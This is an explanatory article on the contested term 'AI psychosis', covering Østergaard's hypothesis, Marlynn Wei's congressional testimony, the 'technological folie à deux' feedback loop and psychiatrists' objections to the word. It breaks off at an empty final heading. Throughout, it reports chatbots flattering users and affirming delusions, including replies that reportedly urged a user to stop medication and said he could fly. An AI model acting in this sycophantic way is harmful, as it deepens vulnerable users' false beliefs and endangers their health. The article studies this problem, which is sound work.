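# The debate over the term "AI psychosis" and Marlynn Wei's place in it

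## What "AI psychosis" refers to and how the term arose

"AI psychosis" is an informal name for cases in which a person's delusions begin or worsen during heavy use of an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT. The phrase came into wide use in mid-2025. It is not a diagnosis, and psychiatrists disagree about whether "psychosis" is the right word for what these people have and whether the phrase wrongly implies that chatbots cause the illness. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei was among the clinicians who adopted the term early. She used it in an article in July 2025 and later wrote about it in testimony to the US Congress.

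Hamilton Morrin, a researcher at King's College London, and his colleagues found three recurring themes in the reported cases, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. People believe they have had a revelation about the nature of reality, believe the AI is sentient or divine, or form a romantic or other attachment to it. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) retells a widely cited case that the New York Times reported. Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, asked ChatGPT about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation, and went on to spend up to 16 hours a day with it. Its replies reportedly described him as one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from inside. The replies also reportedly encouraged him to give up his medication and promised that he could fly if he believed it completely. He eventually realised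 that something was wrong and stepped back.

### The clinical terms

Psychosis is a state of losing touch with reality. Psychiatrists look for delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thinking. It is a syndrome (a group of symptoms that occur together) rather than a single disease, and it occurs in several illnesses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata explained in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* that drug use, trauma, fever and lack of sleep can also trigger it. Lack of sleep complicates nearly every case in this debate, because people who talk to a chatbot through the night are not sleeping.

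A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds against the evidence and that the person's culture does not share. Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Delusion*, adds that people form such beliefs on evidence that does not properly support them, and that the beliefs are often bizarre and can impair functioning. In the clinical sense used here, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, such as a voice in an empty room. Engineers also use the word for a false statement in a chatbot's output, but Østergaard and Nielbo (2023) objected to this usage in *False Responses From Artificial Intelligence Models Are Not Hallucinations*.

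Mania is a period of abnormally elevated or irritable mood and high energy, with racing thoughts, little need for sleep and often an inflated sense of one's own importance. It is characteristic of bipolar disorder. Severe mania can include delusions, usually grandiose ones, so some of the people in the press reports may have been manic.

Sycophancy, a term from AI research, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and since people tend to like agreement, the training rewards it. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) describe sycophancy as validation without reality-testing, meaning that the chatbot affirms a belief and nobody checks whether it is true.

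### Østergaard's hypothesis

The idea behind "AI psychosis" predates the term. In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in the title of an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether generative AI chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had been trying out chatbots himself, and he later said in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that his "gut feeling" had been that they could be risky for such people. He did not suggest that chatbots would make the general public psychotic.

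Østergaard proposed that a form of cognitive dissonance, the strain of holding two conflicting ideas at once, could feed delusions in someone already disposed to them. A conversation with a chatbot is so realistic that the user easily gets the impression of talking to a person, yet the user knows that no person is there. He thought that the difficulty of understanding how the technology works left further room for suspicion. According to Dolan, he also saw a danger in chatbots' tendency to confirm far-fetched ideas.

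The editorial's examples were hypothetical. In one, a user believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot; in another, a user believes that he and ChatGPT have devised a plan to save the planet's climate. Uncertainty about what is at the other end of the conversation could plausibly produce the spying delusion, which is about the chatbot itself, whereas the climate delusion requires only a chatbot that keeps approving of the plan. There were no verified cases of either kind in 2023, and Østergaard advised clinicians to get to know the technology so that they could recognise chatbot-related symptoms if these appeared.

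Østergaard (2025) returned to the subject two years later in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*, which he submitted to *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* on 24 July 2025 and the journal accepted two days later. Since the 2023 editorial, chatbot users, journalists and above all users' relatives had written to him, describing long sessions in which an unusual idea gradually became a conviction. Dolan reports that views of the editorial rose from roughly 100 a month to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, as press coverage grew.

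Those letters are weak evidence on their own. People wrote to Østergaard because they had come across his hypothesis and thought it fitted, so he was unlikely to hear from anyone whose experience contradicted it. The two gravest cases that Aarhus University recounts from the press, both fatal, involved men who already had a mental illness or a history of one. One of them had come to believe that the people around him were conspiring against him, and ChatGPT, which he called "Bobby", appears to have confirmed the belief. Such a case fits the 2023 hypothesis about vulnerable people but does not show how chatbots affect everyone else. Østergaard stressed that such severe consequences are very rare.

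By 2025 sycophancy had become central to his explanation. He compared its effect to Bayesian accounts of psychosis, in which the mind weighs new evidence against prior beliefs but gives too much weight to evidence that confirms a belief and too little to evidence against it. Suppose that a user gives a strange idea a 1 per cent chance of being true and puts it to a chatbot that agrees with everything. The user's estimate should stay at 1 per cent, because the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true. But if the user treats each agreement as twice as likely when the idea is true as when it is false, each reply doubles the odds, and after seven replies the estimate reaches about 56 per cent. A friend who objected at the third message would have interrupted the process.

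Østergaard has also extended the hypothesis to mania, where he expects false beliefs to matter less. A chatbot might instead reinforce an elated mood, match the pace of racing thoughts and keep the user awake.

In his 2025 editorial, Østergaard called for three kinds of research. He wanted clinicians to publish case reports, with their patients' consent, so that the field would no longer depend on press stories. He wanted researchers to interview patients in depth about how their delusions developed, and to run experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees with volunteers and measure their thoughts, mood and brain activity as they talk to it. Only the experiments could isolate the effect of sycophancy, because in them the researcher decides who gets the agreeable chatbot. Østergaard also urged developers to build systems that detect signs of psychosis, such as talk of hidden messages,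 and steer the conversation toward mental-health help. He told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his "personal opinion is quite uninteresting" until someone had tested it.

### What clinicians reported

The best-known clinical account of 2025 came from Sakata, who works at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by August he had hospitalized a dozen people that year for psychosis after excessive time with chatbots. Most of these patients told him about the conversations themselves and showed him transcripts on their phones; one brought a printout. In the other cases, relatives said that the patient had used AI to develop a deeply held theory before the break with reality. Most were young adults with some underlying vulnerability.

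This is better evidence than a forum post. A psychiatrist examined the patients and judged them psychotic, and the transcripts show how a belief grew and what the chatbot contributed to it. Relatives also report that the chatbot use came before the break, but that order does not establish that one caused the other, because psychosis often comes on gradually and a change in habits can be its first sign. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at UCSF, describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause. Heavy chatbot use may be the same kind of sign, or it may worsen or hasten an episode that was coming anyway. Twelve admissions cannot distinguish these possibilities, since nobody can observe the same twelve people without the chatbot. Sarma's group has begun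 asking patients for their chat logs to compare them with what clinicians know of each patient's illness.

Hospital admissions also do not show how common the problem is. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users by August 2025. In a population that large, many people will become psychotic in any year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and some of them will have been using one at the time.

In January 2026 the New York Times published a survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, over 30 of whom described emergencies among patients who used chatbots. In the same weeks the Society of Digital Psychiatry collected 97 responses to its own survey, and JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reported that one in three mental health professionals had encountered "AI psychosis". Both results make it hard to dismiss the phenomenon as the invention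 of a few journalists, but they do not measure how common it is among patients. They count clinicians, so a therapist with one such case in a caseload of hundreds counts the same as a therapist with ten. Clinicians who had seen a case also had more reason to answer.

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specialises in psychosis, told Boles (2026) in the Harvard Gazette interview *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* that the news had led him to expect a wave of such patients in his clinic, but it never came. His account is compatible with the surveys if cases are real but uncommon, so that many clinicians have seen one and few have seen several. Torous also warned that press reports may leave out medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia, and that any case involving AI now gets the label. If so, clinicians who report having seen "AI psychosis" may mean different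 things by it. Hospital records give a more reliable count, and researchers in Denmark and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used them in 2026.

### How the phrase spread

Østergaard can claim the hypothesis but not the term "AI psychosis", though some accounts credit him with it. The titles of both editorials refer to "delusions", and the 2023 title mentions psychosis only to describe people who may be prone to it. Neither Dolan nor Aarhus University attributes the phrase to him when recounting his work. The term's documented spread begins in 2025, outside medicine.

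That spring a 27-year-old teacher started a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis". She wrote that her partner was convinced ChatGPT gave him the answers to the universe, and that in his chat logs the chatbot talked to him as if he were the next messiah. Other users replied with similar stories about people close to them. *Rolling Stone* reported on the thread in May, and Slashdot's *After Reddit Thread on 'ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis', OpenAI Rolls Back GPT4o Update* brought the report to technical readers. OpenAI's stated reason for withdrawing the update was broader than the headline might suggest, namely that the update had made the chatbot overly sycophantic. The word "psychosis" in the thread's title was a layperson's judgement, and nothing in the story indicates that a doctor had examined her partner.

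The press kept the word "psychosis". In *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, Tangermann wrote for the technology site Futurism that ChatGPT may be driving "countless" users into "ChatGPT-induced psychosis", based on the same Reddit stories. Futurism's June article, *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025), dropped "induced". "AI psychosis", the form Wei used in July, also dropped the brand name. Without "induced", the phrase no longer explicitly means that the chatbot caused the illness, though readers can easily take it that way.

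By August, posts about "AI psychosis" had gone viral. The Philadelphia Inquirer, carrying a Washington Post report, compared the phrase to "brain rot" and "doomscrolling", other terms for new behaviours that had caught on online. Ashleigh Golden, who teaches psychiatry at Stanford, told the Post that the term was not in any diagnostic manual but that people had coined it for a real and worrying pattern in which chatbots reinforce messianic, grandiose, religious or romantic delusions. Others used it more loosely. Jon Kole, a psychiatrist and the medical director of the meditation app Headspace, included strong attachment to a chatbot character that is out of keeping with the user's real circumstances. Such an attachment need not involve psychosis. Also in August, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, warned publicly of a "psychosis risk".

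Specialists began to respond in the autumn, when the phrase was already in general use. In September, *Wired* published psychiatrists' objections to the word "psychosis", and O'Toole (2025), in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, noted the new term on the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In October, the newspaper of the American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the main American diagnostic manual, ran a special report by its editor in chief, Adrian Preda. Psychiatric News' *Psych News Special Report AI Induced Psychosis* is an audio version of that report. The report brought professional attention to the subject but did not make "AI-induced psychosis" a diagnosis.

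The phrase now has two different uses. Macquarie Dictionary's *Words to watch March 2026* (2026) includes a cause in its definition, describing AI psychosis as a "proposed emotional condition" in which a chatbot's programmed validation can cause delusion and paranoia after heavy use. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, a viewpoint article for clinicians and researchers, uses the phrase only as a descriptive label, without proposing a new syndrome or making a causal claim.

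## Marlynn Wei's stated position on the term

Marlynn Wei is a psychiatrist and psychotherapist in New York City and, according to UX Magazine, a graduate of Yale Law School. She writes and speaks on AI and mental health, and the research institute Data & Society says her *Psychology Today* articles have nearly four million readers. One of them, dated 21 July 2025, was titled "The Emerging Problem of 'AI Psychosis'". This account of her views draws on her testimony to Congress and on interviews, not on that article.

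### The written testimony

On 18 November 2025, Wei testified before a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee at a hearing on the risks and benefits of AI chatbots. Her fourteen-page written statement, *Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D.*, sorts the risks into three groups: emotional and relational, clinical and safety-related, and systemic and ethical. It covers "AI psychosis" in a few sentences and a short list among the clinical risks, under the heading "Amplification of delusions", which is followed by the popular phrase in brackets and quotation marks. Her own name for the problem therefore refers to a symptom, delusions, and the chatbot's role in amplifying them.

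Wei wrote that the phrase is "not a clinical term" and that it refers to press reports about people who "experience a break with reality while using AI". Because "while" requires only that the two happen at the same time, a case could meet this definition even if the chatbot had no effect on the person. The definition also covers people whom no doctor has examined. She cites her own July article as its source.

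Wei wrote that it "remains uncertain" whether chatbot use can cause "delusion spirals" or contributes to them in people already at risk. She is more cautious than Østergaard, who has said he is "quite certain" of a causal relationship. Her position is not quite neutral, though, because chatbot use does some harm under both alternatives. She does not mention a third possibility, that heavy chatbot use is an early sign of an episode that was coming anyway, as showers were for Sarma's patient.

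### What she said at the hearing

Wei did not use the term "AI psychosis" in her spoken opening statement. According to Rev's transcript, *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*, she named four areas of risk, including "reality testing risks". Reality testing is the clinical term for checking one's thoughts and perceptions against the outside world. She told members of Congress that chatbots flatter users, produce false information and "are not equipped to anchor users in reality". That last phrase describes something chatbots lack, and it applies as much to misinformed users as to deluded ones.

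The members had already heard the phrase from Yvette Clarke, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee. She said in her opening statement that "a new term has been coined, AI psychosis" for cases in which a user's interactions with a chatbot "lead to distorted beliefs or even delusions". Clarke's definition is wider than Wei's because it includes distorted beliefs, which many people hold without being close to psychotic. It is also stronger, because "lead to" presents the chatbot as the cause.

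Representative Balderson asked Wei what AI psychosis was and how common it was. Her answer, as Rev transcribed it, closely followed the written statement. She said that it was not a clinical diagnosis "at this point", that the cases came from the media, and that nobody really knew whether chatbots were causing the psychosis or "fanning the flames" of it. She also said that the rates were mostly unknown, although some platforms had released internal data. The added words "at this point" leave open that a diagnosis might follow.

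Balderson then asked what it was about chatbots that made them objects of psychotic delusions, and here her account changed. Her written statement describes the themes of these episodes as things users believe, such as having discovered a special truth, but in her spoken answer she said chatbots "will claim that the user has discovered something really important". A chatbot that tells a user, unprompted, that he has made a great discovery may be supplying the belief, which is a more serious charge than amplifying a belief the user already held. The difference may be due to Balderson's question, which was about chatbots rather than their users.

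About half an hour later, Representative Rick Allen told Wei that her work identified serious risks, "even AI psychosis", and asked what Congress should require of companies. She replied that companies should disclose how often crises occur, how they handle them, and how many people have "reality-testing issues" while using the product. Only members of Congress say "AI psychosis" in the transcript. Wei referred to the phenomenon as "it" or "this", even when Balderson asked her to explain it, and used "psychosis" only for the established condition. For example, she told the chairman that active psychosis and mania were among the symptoms that should lead a chatbot to refer the user to a higher level of care.

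### The interviews

HuffPost's *'AI Psychosis' Is A Real Problem* quotes a looser definition from Wei, in which the term covers cases of increasing delusional thoughts that are "amplified by AI and possibly induced by AI". This definition includes cause, while the one in her testimony required only that the break with reality happen during AI use. She also sounded surer that chatbots contribute. She said it was "not yet clear if AI use alone can cause this", but that it "can be a component" that feeds and amplifies delusional thoughts. In her testimony, she had written only that the feedback loop "potentially" amplifies such thinking.

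These are differences of degree, and a definition spoken to a journalist is bound to be less exact than one written for Congress. In both, Wei says that the term is not clinical and that nobody has settled whether chatbots alone can cause the problem. The article's bolder descriptions of AI psychosis, as a "real problem" in the headline and "a new condition" in the reporter's own words, are not hers.

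In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Mills Rodrigo (2026) attributes another idea to Wei, "relational drift". People start using a chatbot for work or another practical purpose, and the conversation gradually turns to their personal lives. "You're talking to it for everything else", she explained, "and so it just naturally drifts into that territory." She had described a similar pattern to Congress, where she said that children often turn to chatbots for homework first "and then it can shift". Her testimony also uses the term "conversational drift", but to mean a chatbot growing inconsistent over a long exchange.

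Relational drift explains how someone comes to confide in a chatbot but not how a delusion forms, and most people who drift this way presumably never develop one. Some evidence fits the idea. Mills Rodrigo cites interviews with nine people who had been through delusional spirals, more than half of whom first used chatbots for productivity and practical work. The founder of the Human Line Project, a Canadian group that collects chat logs from people who have had such spirals, estimates that only about 5 per cent of the conversations began with someone seeking therapy. Both groups are small or self-selected. If the pattern holds more widely, it matters for the law, because Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee have banned AI systems designed for mental health treatment but not the general-purpose chatbots where the drift occurs.

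Mills Rodrigo also mentions that Wei is writing a book about "AI delusions". That description is the reporter's, so it does not show that Wei has dropped "psychosis" for a narrower word. "Delusions" was already the main word in her heading of November 2025.

### The feedback loop

Wei took most of her explanation from other researchers. The loop she described to Congress, which she called "technological folie à deux", comes from the July 2025 preprint *Technological folie à deux*. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same main title in *Nature Mental Health*. Folie à deux, French for "madness of two", is an old psychiatric name for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other.

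Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he suspects his colleagues of plotting against him. The chatbot, whose training makes it tend to agree, affirms the suspicion in fluent, confident prose. He takes this as the view of a knowledgeable and sympathetic outsider, so he grows more suspicious and feels more understood by the chatbot. He writes back with more conviction. Because the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, his stronger wording makes its next answer fit the suspicion better than the last. As he spends more time in the conversation, he sees less of the people who might have disagreed with him.

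Østergaard's account requires only that the chatbot always agrees and that the user gives too much weight to each agreement. Dohnány and colleagues add that the chatbot's side of the conversation changes too, and call the result "bidirectional belief amplification". They expect the effect to be stronger in people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and in people who are already isolated.

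To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One played a user with a set level of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six conversational styles, ranging from reinforcing paranoia to asking open questions. Each pair exchanged ten turns about a worrying event at work. Across 300 simulations, each side's paranoia raised the other's. This shows that the loop can occur between two language models, but not that a person would react as the simulated user did. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call many aspects of their proposal speculative. Two of the researchers treat patients in Britain and have seen similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis and mania.

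Chat logs from real users give some support. Mills Rodrigo describes two preprints that Stanford doctoral candidate Jared Moore worked on, which analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. The researchers found that a user could play a strong part in starting a delusion, while the chatbot acted as a "flywheel" that kept it going. Because Moore's research relied partly on logs from the Human Line Project, it is evidence of how such conversations develop once they go wrong, but not of how often they go wrong.

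*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) criticises the analogy with folie à deux. In the classic condition, a psychotic person passes a delusion to a close companion who is not psychotic. If the chatbot takes the first role, the analogy attributes psychosis to a machine, and the paper concludes that the picture "may be more figurative than accurate". It adds that the current diagnostic manuals no longer list folie à deux as a separate disorder. The criticism of the name is fair, but it does little to weaken the case for the mechanism. Dohnány and colleagues state that they use "belief" and "delusion" for chatbots only as shorthand for playing a role, and the loop requires only replies that adapt to the user.

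The objection applies more directly to Wei's summary. She explained the term to Congress as a "shared delusional belief between a human and AI system" and left out the caveat about role-play. She also wrote that the loop was "known as" technological folie à deux, although the name came from a preprint less than four months old. But she gave more prominence than Dohnány and colleagues did to the point that a chatbot, besides agreeing too readily, cannot verify reality beyond what is online. A chatbot trained to be less agreeable still could not find out whether the man's colleagues were plotting against him.

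### The cases and the three themes

Wei cited *Delusions by Design?*, the preprint by Morrin and his colleagues, to support her caution about cause. The preprint covered 17 cases, and the later version in *The Lancet Psychiatry* drew on 20 media reports. The three themes in Wei's testimony match those of Morrin and his colleagues, and at the hearing she credited them to others, saying "they found three patterns". In her written statement, she gave the themes clinical names: grandiose delusions for a special truth or power, religious or spiritual delusions for a godlike AI, and erotomanic delusions for "becoming best friends or falling in love with AI".

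The last of these names fits poorly because an erotomanic delusion, in psychiatry, is the false belief that someone else is in love with the patient. A person who falls in love with a chatbot may hold no false belief, and befriending one is even further from erotomania. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), summarising the same review, describes the theme more broadly as emotional dependence or romantic delusions, which distinguishes dependence from delusion. The clinical names also suggest more knowledge of these people than anyone has, since the diagnoses in most of the reported cases are unknown, as *Rethinking AI Psychosis* points out.

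Morrin and his colleagues describe a process much like the loop in Dohnány and colleagues' paper. In a passage that Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) quotes, they propose that a chatbot designed for engagement and validation "captures the user" and amplifies whatever themes matter most to that person. In their account, this draws the user into further conversation until he loses touch with what other people take to be real and finds it hard to return. The two groups reached similar explanations, but much of what each knew about real cases came from the press, so Wei's phrase "cases in the media" accurately describes their evidence.

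### What Wei added

Wei and Østergaard both think the danger is greatest for people who are already vulnerable, blame chatbots' tendency to agree with users, and want more research. Wei does not cite Østergaard in her testimony, and her July article appeared three days before he submitted his second editorial. Østergaard wanted case reports, interviews and experiments, which clinicians and scientists can do themselves. Wei instead asked for information that only the companies have, such as how often users show signs of psychosis and how the chatbot responds, and for a system for reporting harm. These requests suited a congressional audience, since legislators can compel disclosure.

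She has not published a study of such patients or proposed a new mechanism in the testimony or the interviews. Her contribution has been to explain other people's findings to a large audience in plain language, though the idea of relational drift is her own. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *BJPsych Open*, cites a 2025 *Psychology Today* article by "Wei M". The article has the same title as the one in her testimony's footnote, so the author is this Wei. The paper cites it, alongside two research papers, for the statement that clinicians and researchers have described such cases and increasingly use the name. It relies on other sources for the mechanism. The citation is evidence that the label had spread, but it adds no evidence about what chatbots do.

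### Whether the disclaimer keeps up with the term

Wei attaches a disclaimer to the term nearly every time she discusses it, but a critic can reply that others repeat the term without the disclaimer. Clarke defined it at the hearing with no caveat about cause. Allen listed AI psychosis among the risks Wei had identified, although Wei had told Balderson that nobody knew whether chatbots were causing it. HuffPost printed her caveats under a headline that had none. A two-word phrase is easier to repeat than a sentence about uncertain causation, so a writer who helps to popularise the phrase cannot count on readers receiving both.

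Her defenders could answer that people need a word for a danger before anyone can warn them about it. Balderson asked his question because the danger had a name, and his question let her tell Congress how little anyone knew. Relatives who notice a change in someone at home are also more likely to search for "AI psychosis" than for "AI-associated delusions".

The hearing offers some evidence against this defence as well. When Representative Harshbarger asked what parents should look out for, Wei told her to watch for children who have trouble ending conversations, lose sleep or neglect schoolwork because of them, or withdraw from family and friends. A parent could act on that advice without having heard the word "psychosis". The phrase "AI psychosis" may still bring people to the advice. To test whether it also leaves them believing that chatbots cause psychosis, a survey could show people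 the phrase with and without Wei's disclaimer and ask what they took it to mean.

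## Whether "psychosis" is the right word

Wei says that "AI psychosis" is "not a clinical term", which leaves open whether it is accurate. Critics say it names the wrong symptoms, duplicates existing diagnoses, groups unlike cases together and stigmatises people who are not ill.

### Delusions without the other symptoms

The best-known objection comes from James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London. He considers the word a misnomer because "psychosis" usually means the whole cluster of symptoms, and the reported chatbot cases involve little except delusions. Hart (2025), in *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*, quotes him as calling the cases "predominantly delusions, not the full gamut of psychosis". A month later, in the *Wired* article that O'Toole excerpted, MacCabe proposed "AI delusional disorder" instead. Delusional disorder is the existing diagnosis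 for people who have delusions without the other features of psychosis. MacCabe accepted that some patients might meet the criteria for a psychotic episode, but said there was "no evidence" that AI affected anything except their delusions.

His second premise fits what is known so far. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) compared the reported cases with the symptoms of psychosis in the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Delusions were the most common feature and hallucinations were rare. Some users attributed a "voice" to text on the screen, which is closer to an interpretation than a hallucination. Disorganised thinking was not prominent either, though some users wrote long, rambling texts with the chatbot and adopted its chains of association. However, press reports may omit disorganised thinking,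 since journalists are more likely to mention a delusion, such as a man's belief that he is a prophet, than disconnected sentences.

The first premise is weaker. Alexandre Hudon and Emmanuel Stip note in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* that the DSM-5-TR requires only one of the core symptoms, so delusions alone can be enough. Lehrer points out in the blog post *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* that the manual puts delusional disorder in its chapter on psychotic disorders. Someone with "AI delusional disorder" would therefore have a psychotic disorder. MacCabe's term is more specific than "AI psychosis", but it does not show that "psychosis" is wrong.

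"Delusional disorder" is also too specific for some of the cases. The diagnosis requires delusions that last at least a month. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, the researchers Kasper Møller Nielsen and Lucy Osler hypothesize that many of the reported patients may instead have had acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear suddenly and clear up within days or weeks. Clinicians also do not diagnose delusional disorder in someone who has delusions only during manic episodes. In at least one published hospital case, the patient had delusions along with pressured speech and racing ideas, which can be signs of mania. "Psychosis" can describe a patient who is both manic and deluded.

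Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, give a different reason for rejecting delusional disorder. They describe it as a condition in which the false beliefs are plausible and daily life often continues much as before, while the chatbot cases frequently involve bizarre beliefs and severe disruption. This contrast is too sharp, because the American diagnostic manual has allowed bizarre delusions in delusional disorder since 2013, and someone who loses a job by acting on a delusion can still have the condition.

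The psychologist Derrick Hull, who is helping to build a therapy chatbot at Slingshot AI, also rejects "psychosis", partly because of how quickly one user recovered. As Landymore recounts in *Psychologist Says AI Is Causing Never-Before-Seen Types of Mental Disorder*, a man became convinced through long conversations with ChatGPT that he had founded a new field of "temporal" mathematics. He then showed the theory to Google's Gemini, which described it as an example of how language models can produce convincing but false narratives, and he immediately stopped believing it. Hull says that this does not happen in schizophrenia, and he prefers "AI delusions". But if a single reply from another chatbot ended the belief, it was hardly fixed. The man may have been badly misled rather than deluded, in which case Hull's term would not fit him either.

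### Whether existing diagnoses are enough

Another objection is that psychiatry already has names for these illnesses. Carlbring and Andersson argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) that people with psychosis have always worked the media and technology of their time into their delusions. They conclude that, since only the technology has changed, AI psychosis is "most likely not a new unique diagnostic entity". Nielsen and Osler trace the pattern back to a physician's 1810 account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him.

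Nielsen and Osler add a clinical reason for caution. They follow the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers in distinguishing the form of an experience (whether it is a memory or a hallucination, for example) from its content (what it is about). Schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease can each lead a person to believe that the neighbours are spying, but these conditions may need different treatment. A doctor would therefore learn little about how to treat a patient from a category based on content, such as "delusions involving AI".

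But psychiatry names some illnesses after their triggers. Substance-induced psychosis is one, although its symptoms can closely resemble those of schizophrenia. Knowing the trigger is useful because the patient can stop taking the drug and the doctor can see whether the symptoms clear. If stopping chatbot use had a similar effect, a diagnosis with "AI" in its name could also be useful. Nielsen and Osler object that such a name makes the cause look too simple, and compare "AI-induced psychosis" to a diagnosis of "job loss psychosis". But they acknowledge that substance-induced psychosis seems to depend on a person's predisposition as well as on the drug, so a diagnosis can name a trigger that is not the whole cause. The difference is that doctors know certain drugs can produce psychosis, but do not yet know whether chatbots can.

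The comparison with older technology is also limited because AI is interactive. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that he can convincingly explain to a patient that the television is not talking to them, since it is a one-way medium, but AI "really does talk to you". Carlbring and Andersson accept that this interactivity may change the risk, even if the illness is familiar.

Au Yeung and colleagues, writing in August 2026, ask whether AI psychosis should be a distinct clinical entity. Their main clinical argument in favour is that a chatbot can help to build a delusion, which a radio cannot do. They also expect practical benefits from a recognised category, which could prompt clinicians to ask about chatbot use, much as recognising gaming disorder raised awareness of problem gaming. It could also help researchers to study the same thing and regulators to record harm.

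However, Au Yeung and colleagues point out that the evidence is still thin and that doctors can already record chatbot use as a factor in an existing diagnosis. A category built around psychosis might also draw attention away from other harms, such as a chatbot agreeing with the distorted body image of someone with an eating disorder. A diagnosis can also change the people it describes, an effect philosophers call looping. Someone who learns about AI psychosis, possibly from a chatbot, may begin to interpret their own experience through it.

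Au Yeung and colleagues leave the question open and do not propose diagnostic criteria. Their working definition is the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms in association with intensive or prolonged use of generative AI. In the reports they describe, users repeatedly have the kinds of delusion that Morrin and his colleagues identified, lose sleep and neglect work to keep talking to the chatbot, withdraw from other people, and increasingly let the chatbot make their decisions. This deference differs from the classic psychotic experience of being controlled by an outside force because the users welcome it. Nobody knows how common or specific these patterns are, so Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have been through such episodes to agree on a formal definition.

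Their working definition is already an improvement. *The Psychogenic Machine*, an earlier paper that also had Au Yeung as lead author, used a definition that covered any "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" that followed heavy use. As Nielsen and Osler observe, worry and insomnia in someone with an anxiety disorder can get worse without amounting to psychosis.

Most of the benefits that Au Yeung and colleagues describe do not require a new diagnosis. They recommend that clinicians take a "technological history", asking which chatbots a patient uses, for how long and how late at night, and whether the patient will share the transcripts. Any psychiatrist can already do that. Researchers need a shared definition to count cases, but they can agree on one without adding a disorder to the diagnostic manuals. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a new diagnosis, but not a common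 name.

### One label for four roles

In a 2026 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Torous, the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux argue that "AI psychosis" can refer to several distinct phenomena. Doctors need to know what part the chatbot played in a patient's illness, and the label does not tell them. The three therefore sort cases by the chatbot's role. Four imaginary users illustrate the differences:

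- Catalyst: the chatbot sets off psychotic symptoms in someone who had no history of them. A retired surveyor asks about tide tables, talks to the chatbot every night for a month and becomes certain that the tides carry a message for him.
- Amplifier: the chatbot makes existing symptoms worse. A woman with schizophrenia begins to suspect her neighbours again. The chatbot agrees that they are behaving oddly, and within two weeks she has barricaded her door.
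- Co-author: the chatbot and the user develop a harmful story together, and it encourages the user to act. A man with a grudge against his former employer writes a tale of revenge with a chatbot, and the tale turns into a plan to set fire to the warehouse.
- Object: the delusion is about the chatbot. A student believes that it is an imprisoned angel who watches her through her phone.

Torous gives two examples to show why the distinction matters for treatment. A person developing schizophrenia may come to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers, and will probably develop the illness even if they lose access to the chatbot. But a patient who was managing an illness well may get worse because a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night, and ending that romance could help.

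The roles can overlap because catalyst and amplifier depend on the person's medical history, co-author on what the chatbot wrote, and object on what the delusion is about. If the surveyor came to worship the chatbot, it would be both catalyst and object. Torous and Lehrer also draw the line between catalyst and amplifier differently. Torous describes amplifier cases as those with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, while Lehrer includes people with early, undiagnosed symptoms. A man in the first, unrecognised stage of schizophrenia could therefore fall into either group.

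Torous calls the catalyst role the "truest form of AI psychosis". But Augustin and colleagues suggest that false beliefs in previously healthy people may be less like schizophrenia than like conspiracy beliefs or cult influence, where people seek confirmation and hear no disagreement. If they are right, the term "psychosis" is least accurate when the chatbot contributed most to the beliefs.

A label as broad as "AI psychosis" could be defended in a clinic, since broad names are normal in medicine. "Psychosis" itself covers several illnesses, and a doctor who uses the word then tries to find out which one the patient has. That defense fails for headlines, because nobody follows them with a diagnosis. Torous would like people to ask whether the AI was the catalyst, instead of asking "Is this AI psychosis or not?"

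### Stigma and attachment

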